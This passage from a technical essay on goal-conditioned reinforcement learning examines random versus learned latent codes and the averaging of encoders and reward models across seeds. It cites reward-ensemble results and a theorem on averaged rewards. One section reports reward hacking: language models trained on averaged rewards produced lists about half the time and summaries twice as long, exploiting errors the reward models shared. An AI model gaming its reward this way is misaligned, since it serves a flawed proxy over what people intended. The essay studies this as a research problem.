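The random codes had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with the true distances, but they worked as well as the exact ones. Sakib and colleagues also added increasing amounts of noise to the exact codes. With the most noise on long distances, the codes still ordered nearby goals almost perfectly but tended to put distant goals in reverse order (a rank correlation of −0.41). Success fell by 6.4 percentage points with GCIVL and 5.1 with a second method, and neither drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers do not claim that code quality has no effect, because several confidence intervals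 extended beyond their five-point tolerance.

Six of the nine comparisons between exact and learned codes showed no clear difference. Exact codes did better in two, by 6.4 and 19.5 points, and learned codes did better in one, by 8.2 points. Describing the agent's own position in more detail had a much larger effect. Success in the large maze was 39.6 points higher when Sakib and colleagues attached the random codes to the current state instead of the goal.

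However, these codes were inputs to the policy and not to the reward, which was 0 when the agent reached the goal and −1 otherwise. A policy can learn what to do for each goal as long as each goal has a different code, so random numbers are enough.

The same random codes would be useless for a latent-distance reward. Two lists of 256 independent standard Gaussian numbers are typically about 22.6 apart, with a standard deviation of about 1. The reward −*d* would therefore be 0 in the goal's cell and roughly −22.6 in every other cell, near or far. The small differences between the other cells would be random, so the reward would not guide the agent towards the goal. When the planner uses latent distance, geometry can matter a great deal, as LeWorldModel's results with graph distance show.

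The study identifies a problem for retraining experiments. In RIG, the encoder's latents determine the reward and also serve as the policy's input, so a new encoder can change behavior through either one. An experimenter could isolate the reward's effect by keeping one encoder fixed for the policy's input and retraining only the encoder that computes the reward. Sakib and colleagues tested navigation from position and joint data, so their results may not apply to camera images or to handling objects.

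Even if behavior did not change, the claim about who supplies the goal would still hold, because it concerns what the reward ranks higher.

### Averaging over seeds

A designer who doesn't want the goal to depend on one seed can train several encoders and average their distances. Averaging the latents themselves would not work, because the encoders can differ by a rotation. For example, if one encoder's latents were the negatives of another's, every average would be zero. The designer should also divide each encoder's distances by their mean before averaging, or the encoder with the largest scale would dominate the average. Eisenstein and colleagues had a similar problem with reward models, whose training leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt. They added a term to the training objective that pulls the scores towards zero, so that they could combine scores from different models.

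If the encoders' deviations from their common mean are independent, averaging *K* encoders divides the seed variance by *K* but does not change an error they all share. Suppose the designer wanted A to be nearer than B, but B is nearer by a margin that is normally distributed across seeds, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A single encoder would put A nearer about 2.3 percent of the time, and an average of three encoders would do so about 0.03 percent of the time. Averaging therefore makes the wrong order more likely.

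Eisenstein and colleagues found both effects. They combined five reward models at a time and used each combination to choose among a language model's summaries. They then used a larger reward model to judge how often the chosen summary was better than one from the original language model.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
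| Average of five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Varying the seed from the beginning of pretraining helped more, presumably because those models shared fewer errors. LeWorldModel trains its encoder from scratch, so a new seed changes what the encoder learns. With DINO-WM's frozen encoder, averaging the distances from several runs would not change the reward.

Averaging reward models pretrained with different seeds did not remove the errors they shared. In the helpfulness data, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After the language model was trained on the averaged reward, about half of its answers were lists. In the summary task, the average length doubled. Subtracting the standard deviation of the five scores to penalize disagreement made little difference overall, and it can't penalize an error on which all five models agree.

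*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) later proved a general version of this result. Suppose that *n* training runs produce independent rewards from the same distribution, and a language model is trained on their average with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. As *n* grows, the model's expected true reward approaches what it would achieve by training on *r̄*, the mean reward of all possible runs. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many runs. If *r̄* equals the true reward, this limit is the best possible result under that penalty. Otherwise, the model ends up optimizing the bias that the runs share.

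The number of runs needed also depends on how strongly the language model optimizes the reward. In the worst case, the constant in the theorem's bound is e^(2*M*/λ)/λ, where *M* is the largest size of any reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. With *M* = 1, reducing λ from 1 to 0.5 raises this constant from about 7 to 109. Averaging removes independent errors and keeps shared ones both for language models and for planners that search over latent distances, but the theorem covers only optimal policies for language models.

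Averaging also does not make the ranking independent of the learning algorithm. In the earlier example with a surplus latent coordinate, three functions fitted the training objective equally well but ranked the four points differently. If training reached each function equally often, the average distances to G would be 2.49 for B, 4.30 for C and 4.35 for A, giving the ranking B, C, A. If it reached the third function 80 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent, the distances would be 3.17 for B, 3.40 for A and 4.09 for C, giving the ranking B, A, C. In either case, averaging over enough encoders would produce the same ranking almost every time. That ranking would depend on how often training reaches each function, which the designer did not choose.
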